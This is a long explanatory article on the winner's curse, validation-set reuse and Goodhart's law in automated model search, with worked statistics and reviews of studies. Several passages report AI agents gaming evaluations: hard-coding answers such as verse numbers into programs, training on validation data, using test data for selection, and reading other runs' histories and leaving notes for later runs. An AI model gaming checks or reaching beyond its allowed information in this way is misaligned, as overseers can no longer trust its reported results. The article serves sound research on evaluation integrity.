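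Cawley and Talbot chose the settings by leave-one-out validation, which tests a model on each example after training it on the rest. The flexible version had a better selection score on 11 of the 13 datasets, but on new data it was significantly more accurate on only one, while the simple version was significantly more accurate on most. On a heart-disease dataset with 170 training examples, the flexible version had a selection score of 37.0, compared with 42.6 for the simple version (lower is better), but its error rate on new data was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple version. These searches used earlier scores to choose later settings, which gave them more chance to fit the noise than the single round of selection described above.

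Cawley and Talbot conclude that low noise in a selection score matters at least as much as being right on average, because adding the same error to every score does not change which candidate wins.

### The best of several runs

Keeping the best of several runs adds another round of selection. On the Heilbronn problem, Oved and colleagues found the following expected scores, in hundredths:

| Method | One run | Best of 40 runs |
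|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 3.039 | 3.498 |
| EvoX | 2.955 | 3.523 |
| OpenEvolve | 2.931 | 3.388 |

AdaEvolve scores highest when each system gets one run, and EvoX scores highest when each gets 40. OpenEvolve comes last in both columns, but a paper that compared OpenEvolve's best of 40 runs with single runs of the other two would show it winning by 11%.

The evaluator computes this score from the positions of the points, so the best of 40 runs is a good arrangement, not a lucky measurement. But the best score is a poor guide to what a single run will produce. The right-hand column also depends on just one run for each method, and EvoX's 0.7% lead might not appear again in another 40 runs.

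Zhang and Zhao's comparison gave Orcetra many more chances to be lucky than its two competitors, FLAML and AutoGluon. Orcetra reported the best of its dozens of test scores, while the other two chose a model using the training data and were tested once. On the datasets that Zhang and Zhao later re-ran, Orcetra had won 59.4% of the comparisons. It won 34.3% when it had to choose on separate validation data and all three systems had equal computing resources. The selection rule accounted for 4.8 points of the fall. It inflated accuracy by at most 0.27 points, which could change that many results only if the systems were nearly level on many datasets. Unequal computing time accounted for most of the rest of the fall, as Orcetra had typically used 120 seconds under a nominal limit of 60.

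Public rankings can have the same problem. Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by people's votes between pairs of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered several models on the real site and found that multiple entries could bring an advantage even when the models were identical.

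### Measuring the finalists again

The most direct remedy is to measure the winner on data that the search has not used. Luck in the new data did not help it win, so its new score is right on average. This works only if the noise is also new. Rerunning a random simulation is enough, but a model that always gives the same answers will get the same 841 of the 1,000 questions right every time, so the team needs new questions.

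Testing ten finalists on 1,000 new questions takes 10,000 answers, 1% of the million in the original search. The questions are harder to supply, because the team must write them or hold them back from the search. If the team then reports the highest of the ten new scores, it has selected on noise again, and with ten equally good finalists that score could be 1.9 points too high. It can avoid this by using the new scores to choose a model and then measuring that model on a third set of questions.

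An unbiased score may still be far from the true value. Hu and Tang measured the starting and final instructions on 64 fresh items. This removed the average bias in the reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Halving that error would take about four times as many items.

Setting data aside for confirmation leaves less for selection. Hu and Tang chose the best candidate on half of the selection items and accepted it only if it also beat the current version on the other half. Over whole runs, this did no better than accepting every apparent improvement.

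### Nested validation

If data are scarce, nested validation lets every example contribute to both selection and testing, but never in the same round:

1. Divide the data into ten parts and set one aside.
2. Run the whole search on the other nine, dividing them again to score the candidates.
3. Train the chosen candidate on the nine parts and test it on the tenth.
4. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the ten results.

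The team then runs the search on all the data to get the final model. The average describes the search procedure, not that model, because the ten searches may choose different settings.

When Cawley and Talbot chose two settings once, using all the data, instead of nesting the choice within each test, ten-fold cross-validation underestimated the error on all 13 datasets, by up to 1.19 points. They also examined a popular shortcut, which chooses settings on the first five of many random divisions of the data and uses the median values for the rest. With full nesting, three classifiers were nearly tied, with average ranks of 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08. When only one of them used the shortcut, its average rank improved to 1.23 while the other two each averaged 2.38, and this false lead was statistically significant.

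Using ten outer parts takes about ten times as much computation, plus the final search. Cawley and Talbot could run all their experiments on one workstation, but the 40 runs that Oved and colleagues made for each method and task used 194 million tokens on average, so ten repetitions would use nearly two billion. A single held-out test is more practical for a search of that size.

### Shrinkage without new data

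Shrinkage needs no further measurements, but it does require an estimate of h. If the errors are independent, the real variance is the score variance minus the noise variance, or 2.6 − 1.6 = 1.0 in the example above. Hu and Tang used a version that allows for shared errors. With 16 items, it brought the winners' average advantage within 0.6 points of the held-out value, compared with 5.0 points for the raw scores. Estimates of h from single runs were imprecise.

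The formula also assumes that true quality varies smoothly around a mean, so it would attribute one breakthrough among 1,000 mediocre candidates mostly to luck. Medical statisticians face this problem when they pick the best of several treatments. In the simulations in *Estimation in multi‐arm two‐stage trials with treatment selection and time‐to‐event endpoint*, shrinkage worked very well when all the treatments were equally good, but was more biased than the raw estimate when their effects differed widely.

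Tweedie's formula avoids having to assume a distribution for true quality. If z is a score in units of its standard error and p(z) is the density of all the scores, the expected true value is

z + d/dz ln p(z).

*Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes the use of this correction in genetics, where researchers can estimate p from very many measured effects. A small search provides fewer scores for estimating p, which is hardest to estimate at the edge of the distribution, where the winner lies. The alternative is to specify the likely range of true quality before the search. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* quotes the statisticians Hughes and Pocock's warning that this "works best in the hands of prior specifiers who are realists by nature". An optimistic range hardly shrinks the winning score.

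### Reporting the number of trials

Reporting how many candidates and runs the winner came from takes almost no effort. A reader who also knows the standard error can calculate s√(2 ln n) and see whether luck could explain a lead. Subtracting the whole amount would usually overcorrect, as Orcetra's results show.

Publishing the score of every run is more useful, because a reader can then compare methods at any number of runs. If the scores of n runs in ascending order are y₁ to yₙ, then yᵢ is the best of a random group of k runs when the other k − 1 come from the i − 1 below it. The expected best of k is therefore

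Σᵢ yᵢ·C(i − 1, k − 1)/C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Oved and colleagues used this method for the Heilbronn scores, and it needs no extra runs.

Such reporting may be rare. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 systems that automatically revise the code or settings of recommendation and ranking software. None compared its search with a random search of equal budget or reported how much results on a sealed test varied between sessions. A full count of attempts would also include abandoned runs and settings someone tried by hand, since each was another chance at a lucky score.

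## Does using the same validation set again and again ruin it?

The formulas for the winner's curse assume that all candidates exist before anyone looks at the validation data. Most automated searches break this assumption by using the scores of early candidates to write later ones, so later candidates depend partly on the particular examples in the validation set. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse. In theory it can do far more damage than picking one lucky winner, though in practice the damage has often been small.

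### What the scores give away

Let n be the number of validation examples and k the number of candidates. If a team fixes every candidate in advance, the probability that at least one score is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k·exp(−2ε²n).

With 4,000 examples and 1,000 candidates, there is a 95% chance that every score is within 3.6 points of the true accuracy. For a million candidates the margin is only 4.7 points, because it grows roughly as √((ln k)/n) for k candidates and n examples.

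This formula treats each candidate as fixed while the validation examples vary. A candidate built from earlier scores isn't fixed, since different examples would have led to a different candidate. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how badly the formula can then fail, using an attack that needs no skill at the task. The attacker is like a pupil who knows none of the answers to a quiz of 4,000 true-or-false questions. She may hand in as many answer sheets as she likes, and the teacher returns only the total mark for each.

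1. The pupil fills in 1,000 sheets at random.
2. She throws away the sheets that scored below half, which leaves about 500.
3. For each question, she gives the answer that most of the remaining sheets give.

The remaining sheets are right on about 50.6% of the questions on average. Because each question gets 500 votes, each slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is right about 61% of the time. The best single sheet would score only about 52.6%. On a new quiz, the pupil would score about 50%, the same as chance.

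The attack raises the score by about 0.23√(k/n) when k, the number of sheets, is well below n. Quadrupling the number of sheets therefore roughly doubles the false gain, while quadrupling the number of fixed candidates barely changes the error.

Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. They copied the scoring of Kaggle, a prediction competition website that then rounded scores to five decimal places. The public score improved steadily, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%. Their analysis shows that rounding gives no protection unless it is coarser than about 1/√n, where n is the number of public labels, or 1.6 percentage points here.

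This can happen without anyone intending an attack. A search does much the same thing when it tries 1,000 useless changes to a program, keeps the 500 with the higher scores and combines them.

### Revealing less of the validation set

One defence is to put an algorithm between the search and the held-out data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, call theirs Thresholdout. The search can use the training data freely, but for each model it submits, the algorithm does the following:

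1. It computes the model's score on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as one point, plus some random noise, it returns the training score.
3. Otherwise it returns the held-out score with noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose a model scores 90% on the training data. If it scores 89.8% on the held-out data, Thresholdout will probably return 90%, which reveals only that the two scores are close. If the held-out score is 84%, Thresholdout returns a number near 84% and deducts one unit from the search's budget. The noise ensures that changing any single held-out example would barely change the probability of any answer. This property, called differential privacy, makes the answers of little use for fitting individual examples.

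Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen error τ of the truth until the budget runs out. A held-out set on the order of B·ln(m)/τ² examples is enough for m queries and a budget of B, and for large budgets the factor B falls to about √B. The required size grows only with the logarithm of m, so the search can make an enormous number of queries as long as few of its models overfit the training data.

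However, the constants in the proof are very large. For 1,000 queries, a budget of ten and errors below five points with 95% probability, the theorem's conditions require about 70 million held-out examples. The theorem is more useful for showing how the requirement grows than for choosing the size of a real held-out set. Modern neural networks also often fit their training data almost perfectly, so nearly every query would exceed the threshold and use up budget. Dwork and colleagues note that the first estimate need not come from the training data, so it could come from a second validation set instead.

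When a candidate's error rate is lower than the best reported one by more than a margin η, Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, reports the new rate, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old one. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, bases this on what it calls the leaderboard principle, that researchers care only whether a new model beats the previous best.

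An error rate between 0 and 1 can improve by η only about 1/η times. A complete record of the Ladder's answers therefore needs only the position and size of each improvement, which takes about (1/η)·log(k/η) bits. Each possible record leads to one possible next candidate. This limits the number of candidates the search could ever reach, and the formula for fixed candidates can cover them all at once. A smaller margin gives a more precise score but allows more improvements, and the best compromise has an error of the order of

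(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

The number of candidates again appears only inside a logarithm. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k/n), even when the candidates are fixed in advance.

For practical use, they set the margin to one standard error of the difference between the new candidate and the best one. This version has no proof, but it withstood the random-guess attack, and its bias was no larger than that of the best of k random sheets. On average, only seven or eight of 1,000 random sheets beat every sheet before them, so the attacker has very few to combine.

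The Ladder gives less protection against someone with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of examples needed for its guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A team that runs 40 searches against the same validation set and combines the results is much like a competitor with 40 accounts.

### Why old benchmarks still work

Researchers have tuned models against the same public test sets for years, usually without any such protection. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reviews several studies that looked for overfitting from this reuse and found little.

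Recht and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original procedures. Models scored noticeably lower on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets largely carried over to the new ones. If researchers had gained their last five points through adaptive overfitting to the old test images, those points should have disappeared on the new ones. The results are closer to what we would expect if the new images were somewhat harder, which would lower every score but leave most of the differences between models intact.

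Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Kaggle scores entries on one part of the test data during a competition and on another part for the final ranking, so the researchers could compare scores on reused and fresh data.

Blum and Hardt had seen the same in a Kaggle competition to predict the quality of photographs, which received 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams. The leading entries did slightly worse on the reused data than on the fresh data, the opposite of what overfitting would cause. When Blum and Hardt recalculated the rankings with the Ladder, only a few neighbouring places in the top ten changed. The competition therefore shows that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking that overfitting hasn't distorted, though it couldn't show that the Ladder was needed.

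The leading entries in that competition made mistakes on roughly the same photographs. Mania and colleagues (2019) offer this similarity as a general explanation. It leaves less room for luck, as it does in a single round of selection. Two models whose answers differ on only 5% of 10,000 examples can differ in score only through those 500. Mania's team prove that the more the models' answers match, the more often researchers can safely reuse a test set. By contrast, any two of the pupil's sheets differ on about half the questions.

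Another possible explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers who use a test set only to see whether a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect running the Ladder algorithm by hand. Feldman and colleagues (2019) also show that reuse can do less harm when a task has many possible answers. A random guess among ImageNet's 1,000 classes is almost always wrong, so combining random guesses gains little.

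These results don't cover every kind of search. Schneider and colleagues (2025) reanalysed a large collection of hyperparameter searches and found that overfitting to the validation data was common. It was usually mild, but sometimes the chosen settings did worse on new data than the defaults.

### Strategies that fit in a short prompt

Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation on AI research agents, namely that good strategies are short. An agent may see hundreds of validation scores, but what it finally recommends might be "a 12-layer network, this optimiser, this batch size". If a short message can carry everything the final model owes to the validation set, only a limited number of final models were ever possible. With |M| possible messages, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the validation score of every model they could produce is within

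√(ln(2|M|/δ)/(2n))

of the truth. This is the formula for fixed candidates again, with messages in place of candidates.

Even a short message can identify a model whose high score is partly luck. Ten bits are enough to say which of 1,000 equally good models scored highest, and that score is still too high because of the usual winner's curse. But ten bits are too few for the pupil's trick, which takes about 1,000 bits to record whether she kept each of the 1,000 random sheets.

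The experiments covered eight datasets, including census records, images and text. An "explorer" agent, Claude Opus running in Claude Code, trained models for up to several hundred rounds and received a validation score for each. A second agent then summarised the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A third, the "reproducer", received only this summary and the training data. For one text-classification task, the 64-token summary specified a pretrained language model and its optimiser, learning rate and batch size.

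The researchers tried this at 41 points where an explorer had reached a new best score. At 38 of them, the reproducer's validation score was no more than 5% worse than the explorer's, with either length of summary. The three failures were on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A language-modelling strategy with about 30 unusual choices could be reproduced from a 16-token summary but not from an eight-token one. Reproducers with an empty summary did only about as well as the explorers' first attempts, so the agents' general knowledge doesn't explain the later gains. The explorers' own validation scores also stayed close to their scores on held-out data.

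In a second experiment, explorers learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best. On all eight datasets, their held-out results were as good as those of explorers that saw full scores, or slightly better. This version of the Ladder also gives a guarantee for the explorer's own models. If the search stops after 50 models or seven improvements, about 14 million sequences of answers can end in the seventh improvement, and with 5,000 examples the margin of error is 4.7 points. A sharper formula for classification tasks gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points. The actual differences between validation and held-out accuracy were at most 1.9 points.

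To check that compression could fail, the researchers then tried to make agents overfit. They gave the agents the validation examples, told them to maximise the validation score at all costs, and on some tasks shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. The agents trained on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 points, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. A reproducer with a 128-token summary failed to match the explorer at all 38 of these points, and at only six of the other 64.

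If a result cannot be reproduced from a short summary, that is therefore good evidence that the agent trained on the validation data. The experiment does not show whether the method would detect the subtler overfitting that comes from reading scores, because the agents that saw only scores barely overfitted.

The formal argument is also weaker than the experiments. For a 32-token message from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a validation set of 5,000 examples, the formula gives a margin of about 20 percentage points, because it counts every possible string of tokens, including nonsense. The formula applies to the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. It also assumes that the language model did not see the validation data during its original training. Bertran and colleagues think it unlikely that the model saw the data, but could not rule it out.

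### Noise that looked like overfitting

Other agent experiments seemed to show serious overfitting. In MLE-bench, agents enter past Kaggle competitions and win medals based on how they would have ranked among the human entrants. Toledo and colleagues (2025) found that submitting the candidate with the best test score, instead of the one with the best validation score, would have raised the share of an agent's attempts that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. The agents had evidently produced better candidates than they submitted, but the figure overstates what a fairer selection method could gain, because choosing by test score also favours candidates that were lucky on the test. Toledo's team also found that longer runs could make the submissions worse.

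In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) suspected that the evaluation was at fault. Each agent in the earlier systems split the data its own way, then calculated and reported its own score. A weak candidate could win because it drew an easy validation set. A bug could also produce a perfect score that no later candidate could beat.

Their own system, AIRA2, splits the labelled data once. The agents get 80% for training, the search uses 10% to compare candidates, and the remaining 10% is used to make the final choice. The agents never see the labels in either 10% portion, and separate software calculates every score. The table shows the effect on 30 MLE-bench competitions. A percentile rank of 70 means an agent placed ahead of about 70% of the entries.

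| Evaluation | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents report their own scores | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden validation data | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Each average has a standard error of about four points. The differences are 15.0 and 19.7 points in the table, but 13.0 and 18.4 in the paper's text.

The researchers also chose the final candidate in two ways, using either the 10% that had guided the search or the 10% it had never used, and the test results were almost the same. If the search had overfitted its validation examples, the unused ones should have led to a noticeably better choice. The new system reused its validation data more strictly than the old ones had, but because it scored every candidate on the same examples, much of the luck in their scores was shared and did not affect which one won.

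AIRA2 removed all the evaluation changes together in its comparison, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the fixed examples and how much from the hidden labels or outside scoring. The paper also warns that true overfitting may appear when agents have more computing power.

### When agents can see the answers

The outcome was different when agents could see the correct answers. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program for an app that checks people's memorisation of the Quran. The program had to identify the verses in the transcript of a recitation and divide the text between them. It also had to reject recordings that were not recitations. The score was the sum of three error rates, and a program that rejected everything scored 2.0. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each had three runs of up to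 30 experiments or one hour.

In the first study, the score came from the same 258 recordings that the agents were working on, and each failure report included the correct verses. Codex's scores were about a tenth of Claude Code's (lower is better). Its final programs had 19 to 41 verse numbers written directly into the code, while Claude Code's had none. One Codex program looked for a particular garbled transcript and returned the verse for it. The Claude Code runs had all stopped by 13 experiments. At that point Codex was only modestly ahead, and it gained most of its final lead later.

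The researchers then repeated the study with 107 recordings held back for a final test. They also told the agents about the held-out recordings, removed the correct verses from the failure reports and isolated the runs from one another. Codex's programs no longer contained any memorised verse numbers. The table gives the average scores.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First study, visible recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
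| Second study, visible recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Second study, held-out recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Held-out recordings, without the rejection error | 0.121 | 0.085 |

Codex's worse overall score on the held-out recordings comes from one mistake. The test contained only two recordings that were not recitations, and one Codex program accepted one of them, which added 0.5 to its score. On the main task, Codex's programs did better than Claude Code's. In two runs, Codex lowered its score on the visible recordings to about 0.008, but scored 0.08 to 0.09 on the held-out ones. The extra tuning was mostly wasted, but it does not seem to have made the programs worse.

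The paper's conclusion credits the end of memorisation to "one paragraph of disclosure", meaning the notice about the held-out recordings. Elsewhere the paper more carefully credits all four changes together. Removing the correct verses from the reports could have been enough by itself, since Codex had been memorising them. Only a study that changed one thing at a time, with more than three runs per agent, could separate the effects.

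Agents also found information that nobody had meant to give them. A Codex run used the project's shared version history to read earlier logs and the unfinished program of a Claude Code run. Two Claude Code runs saved notes for future runs in the agent's long-term memory. The researchers discarded the contaminated runs in the second study and started each new run from a fresh copy with no shared history.

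*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with published scientific models. When the researchers gave agents the original research code and data, the agents gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks, for instance by using test data to choose a model or writing the outputs into the program. The researchers then hid the test data, had a separate agent score the results and had another audit each run. The auditors found no gaming on any of 20 benchmarks. Auditors built on models from three companies had each detected the known cases of gaming from the first trial, but they might still miss a new kind.

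### How much reuse a validation set can take

The pupil and Bertran's explorers both received full numerical scores, so the amount of feedback alone does not explain why she gained 11 false points and they gained almost none. She combined hundreds of differences that were too small to mean anything, while the explorers chose among a few options, such as network designs, whose effects were large enough to persist on new data. Reusing a validation set is therefore riskier when a search combines many tiny differences, for example by weighting hundreds of models by their validation scores or adjusting thousands of settings independently.

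Reuse is also riskier with a small validation set. Bertran and colleagues' classification tasks had between 5,000 and 50,000 validation examples. Hu and Tang found a nine-point overstatement with 16 examples, and it arose in the first round, before any long series of adaptive steps. Where the agents could see the answers, as in the first recitation study, a large validation set offers little protection, because a program can store the answers.

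A team that wants a guarantee can estimate how many examples it needs. For 1,000 candidates fixed in advance, about 2,100 examples are enough to keep every score within five percentage points of its true value, with 95% probability. If the search uses earlier results to choose new candidates, but is told only whether each one beat the best so far and stops after 20 improvements, Bertran and colleagues' formula gives about 20,000. That figure is an upper limit, and their experiments suggest that ordinary searches need far fewer.

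The same reasoning applies to held-out data that a search consults occasionally. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Arbor, a research agent that explores with one set of data and replaces its current best program only if the new one also scores higher on a second, "held-out" set. Because these checks influence the search, the second set is another validation set. The search learns little from the checks, though. Twenty checks with yes-or-no results allow about a million possible sequences of results, so with 10,000 examples the final score would be within about three points of its true value with 95% probability. A team that needs a more exact figure would have to measure the final program on data not used in these decisions.

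## When does more searching make the result worse?

A larger search can find a better model even when the winning score overstates that model's accuracy by more. Among the 1,000 models whose true accuracies averaged 80%, with a standard deviation of one point, the best score was about 85.2%, and the model that earned it had an expected accuracy of 82.0%. If the team tests 10,000 such models, the best score rises to about 86.2% and the winner's expected accuracy rises to 82.4%, so the overstatement grows from 3.2 points to 3.8.

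In other searches, the winner's true quality falls as its score rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the metric further is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. A graph of the best score does not show which case applies, because the best score never falls.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

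Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the failures of metrics by their cause.

The regressional form includes the winner's curse, in which selecting for a high metric also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest player is seldom the best.

In the extremal form, the search selects candidates unlike those for which the metric was a good guide. Someone may have fitted too simple a rule to ordinary cases, as the baker did with her straight line. Or the relationship between the metric and what is wanted may change, as when the wind blows harder than a gauge can register.

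The causal form needs someone to intervene. A wind map may correctly show the best site for a windmill, but building many windmills there slows the wind and makes the map wrong. The adversarial form needs another agent with goals of its own. In a possibly untrue story, the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the regressional and extremal forms require only selection. They can therefore arise in any search, even one whose candidates are lists of numbers. Goodhart's banks, which changed their behaviour when the rules changed, belong with the other two forms.

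Some exploits fit the scheme badly. The GenProg program that deleted its target files resembles the causal form, because it changed the measurement without improving the result, but nobody decided to intervene. An edit happened to delete the files, and selection kept it. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional one hardly seems to be what the original law was about.

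With normal noise, the regressional form produces the pattern seen in the 10,000 models, where quality keeps rising but more slowly than the score. A fall in quality has another cause, often the extremal form. *Embedded Agency* calls this form harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

### One exploit in 10,000

Quality can fall with more searching even when there is no noise, as a simple model shows. Suppose each candidate is drawn independently and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an exploit. The other candidates' true values follow a standard normal distribution, and the evaluator measures them exactly. An exploit has a true value of 0 but outscores all of them.

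The chance that n candidates include no exploit is (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ. In that case the winner is the best honest candidate, whose expected value is κₙ, the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Otherwise the winner is worth 0. The winner's expected true value is therefore

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ × κₙ.

| Candidates | Chance of no exploit | κₙ | Winner's expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% | 2.51 | 2.48 |
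| 1,000 | 90.5% | 3.24 | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 3.85 | 1.42 |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 4.38 | 0.0002 |

The gain from searching grows slowly, with κₙ increasing roughly as √(2 ln n), while the chance of avoiding every exploit shrinks exponentially with n. The expected value peaks at about 900 candidates, when only about 9% of searches contain an exploit, so it is best to stop well before an exploit is likely.

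These averages combine two very different outcomes. With 10,000 candidates, 37% of searches return something excellent and 63% return something worthless. No single search gets gradually worse, and a team that runs only one may see nothing wrong.

If only one candidate in a million is an exploit, the peak moves to about 50,000 candidates and rises to about 4.0. If exploits do harm, the peak comes at a smaller number of candidates. With the original rate and an exploit worth −10 instead of 0, the expected value at 1,000 candidates is 2.0, down from 2.4 at 100.

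A rate of one in 10,000 is plausible. In the transaction searches that Oved and colleagues audited, three of 120 runs ended in an exploit. If each counts as one discovery, the rate is about one in 8,000 programs. But those searches built new programs from old ones, so their candidates were not independent draws, and an exploit could become common soon after it first appeared.

### Whose tail is heavier

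The evaluator in that model makes only one kind of error. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, consider errors of any size. They write the score as V + X, where V is the true value and X is an independent error, and pick a candidate at random from those that score at least t. A higher t represents a harder search.

The answer depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how fast very large values become rare. A normal distribution has a light tail. Fewer than 1% of the values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean reach 5. A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. For example, if the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x³, then 51% of the values above 4 also exceed 5, and 51% of those above 40 also exceed 50.

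Suppose a candidate's score is the sum of its true value and an error, and it scores 10. If the two are independent and standard normal, a value of 5 with an error of 5 is about e²⁵ times as likely as a value of 0 with an error of 10. Value and error therefore both contribute to a high score, and candidates with higher scores have higher true values on average. If the tails are heavy, one part near 10 and the other near 0 is more likely than both near 5, which would take two rare events. A very high score then comes almost entirely from one part, which is the error if its tail is much heavier.

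Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two theorems about this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, both assuming that V and X are independent and that V has a finite average.

1. Suppose X has a heavy tail (strictly, a "subexponential" one), and tᵖ × P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to 0 for some p greater than 1. Then as t rises, the expected true value of the selected candidates returns to the average of all candidates.
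2. Suppose P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to 0, as it does for a normal error, and V has no upper limit. Then the expected true value grows without limit.

In the first case, moderate selection can help, but extreme selection gives no benefit. Thomas and Kwa call this catastrophic in the same sense as "catastrophic forgetting", where a network loses a skill completely. Selecting for the score still cannot do worse on average than choosing at random, because they assume that error and value are independent.

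Both theorems describe a limit, and a practical search may stop far short of it. In a variant of the earlier model, exploits have normally distributed true values, like the other candidates, and get 20 extra points. The error is now independent of true value and is always either 0 or 20, so the winner's true value should eventually grow without bound. It does, because once there are many exploits, the search picks the best of them. The winner's expected true value is about 1.5 at 100,000 candidates, 2.5 at a million and 3.2 at ten million, which is only slightly better than at 1,000.

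### When the error depends on the value

In practice, a metric's errors are seldom independent of quality. Thomas and Kwa expect more ambitious plans to have larger effects and to be harder to judge. A critical review posted with their article calls independence implausible for most of the cases people worry about. Its example is a smiling face, which is ordinarily a sign of a happy person but would not be in a world full of lifelike dummies.

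Weakening the assumption is harder than it looks. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the evaluator is right on average at every level of quality. True values follow a standard normal distribution. The evaluator adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of candidates whose true values are within one standard deviation of the average, and measures all others exactly.

If the same noise applied to every candidate, the expected true value would be a fifth of the score and would rise without limit. In the example, a very high score almost always belongs to a middling candidate with a lucky error, because scores that high that reflect true value are much rarer. The expected true value therefore has a limit. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but the correct limit is 1, because candidates near the top of the middle range need less luck. They are still right that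 measuring the best candidates more accurately has made the search worse at finding them.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalizes Goodhart's law without assuming that error and value are independent. But an engineer can't determine from theory alone how the two are related in a particular search, because that requires comparing some scores with true values.

### Goals that compete for the same resources

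*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that optimizing a metric that leaves something out can lower true value, even when the metric correctly measures everything it covers.

One example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. All four compete for limited attention and screen space, so the model limits the sum of their squares to 100. The metric is the sum of only revenue and engagement quality, because those are easier to measure.

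Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, and diversity and well-being each start at 7. The table shows the effect of a system that raises revenue and engagement equally and lowers diversity and well-being equally, with a floor of zero.

| Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Metric | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

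At first, improving the metric helps, because revenue and engagement are low and can be raised with little loss of diversity or well-being. Later, the loss of diversity and well-being outweighs each further gain, and the system ends up worse than it started.

The general theorem states that true value eventually falls below any given level. It assumes that people want more of every attribute, that every attribute uses up some of the shared resource, and that the optimiser keeps moving towards the metric's highest possible value. Moving far enough in any direction must also lead to a state that is impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the table, the floor of zero prevents such a fall, so the loss is limited.

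The KV-cache search behaved much like this model. Its metric measured accuracy but not memory savings, which compete with accuracy, and the winning programs saved no memory. The search for cap sets is different because its checker tests everything the mathematicians asked for.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to have the optimiser hold every omitted attribute constant. A gain on a suitable metric is then a real gain, but someone has to know what the metric omitted. The second is for people to keep changing the metric to reward whatever matters most at the moment. In the model, this works if the optimiser wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to react, and it relies on their judgement of what matters most.

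### Choosing the best of n answers

In best-of-n search, a chatbot writes n answers to a question and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured when this search starts to make the answers worse.

Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of the results to train "proxy" models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The search used only the proxy's scores, but the researchers could look up the gold score of every answer the search selected.

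They measured search pressure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P ln(P/Q), which expresses how far the distribution of selected answers, P, departs from that of ordinary answers, Q. For best-of-n it has a simple formula. Let u be the fraction of ordinary answers that score below a given answer. For an ordinary answer, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and so the divergence is

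∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 3.6 for 100 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score fitted the curve

R = d(a − bd),

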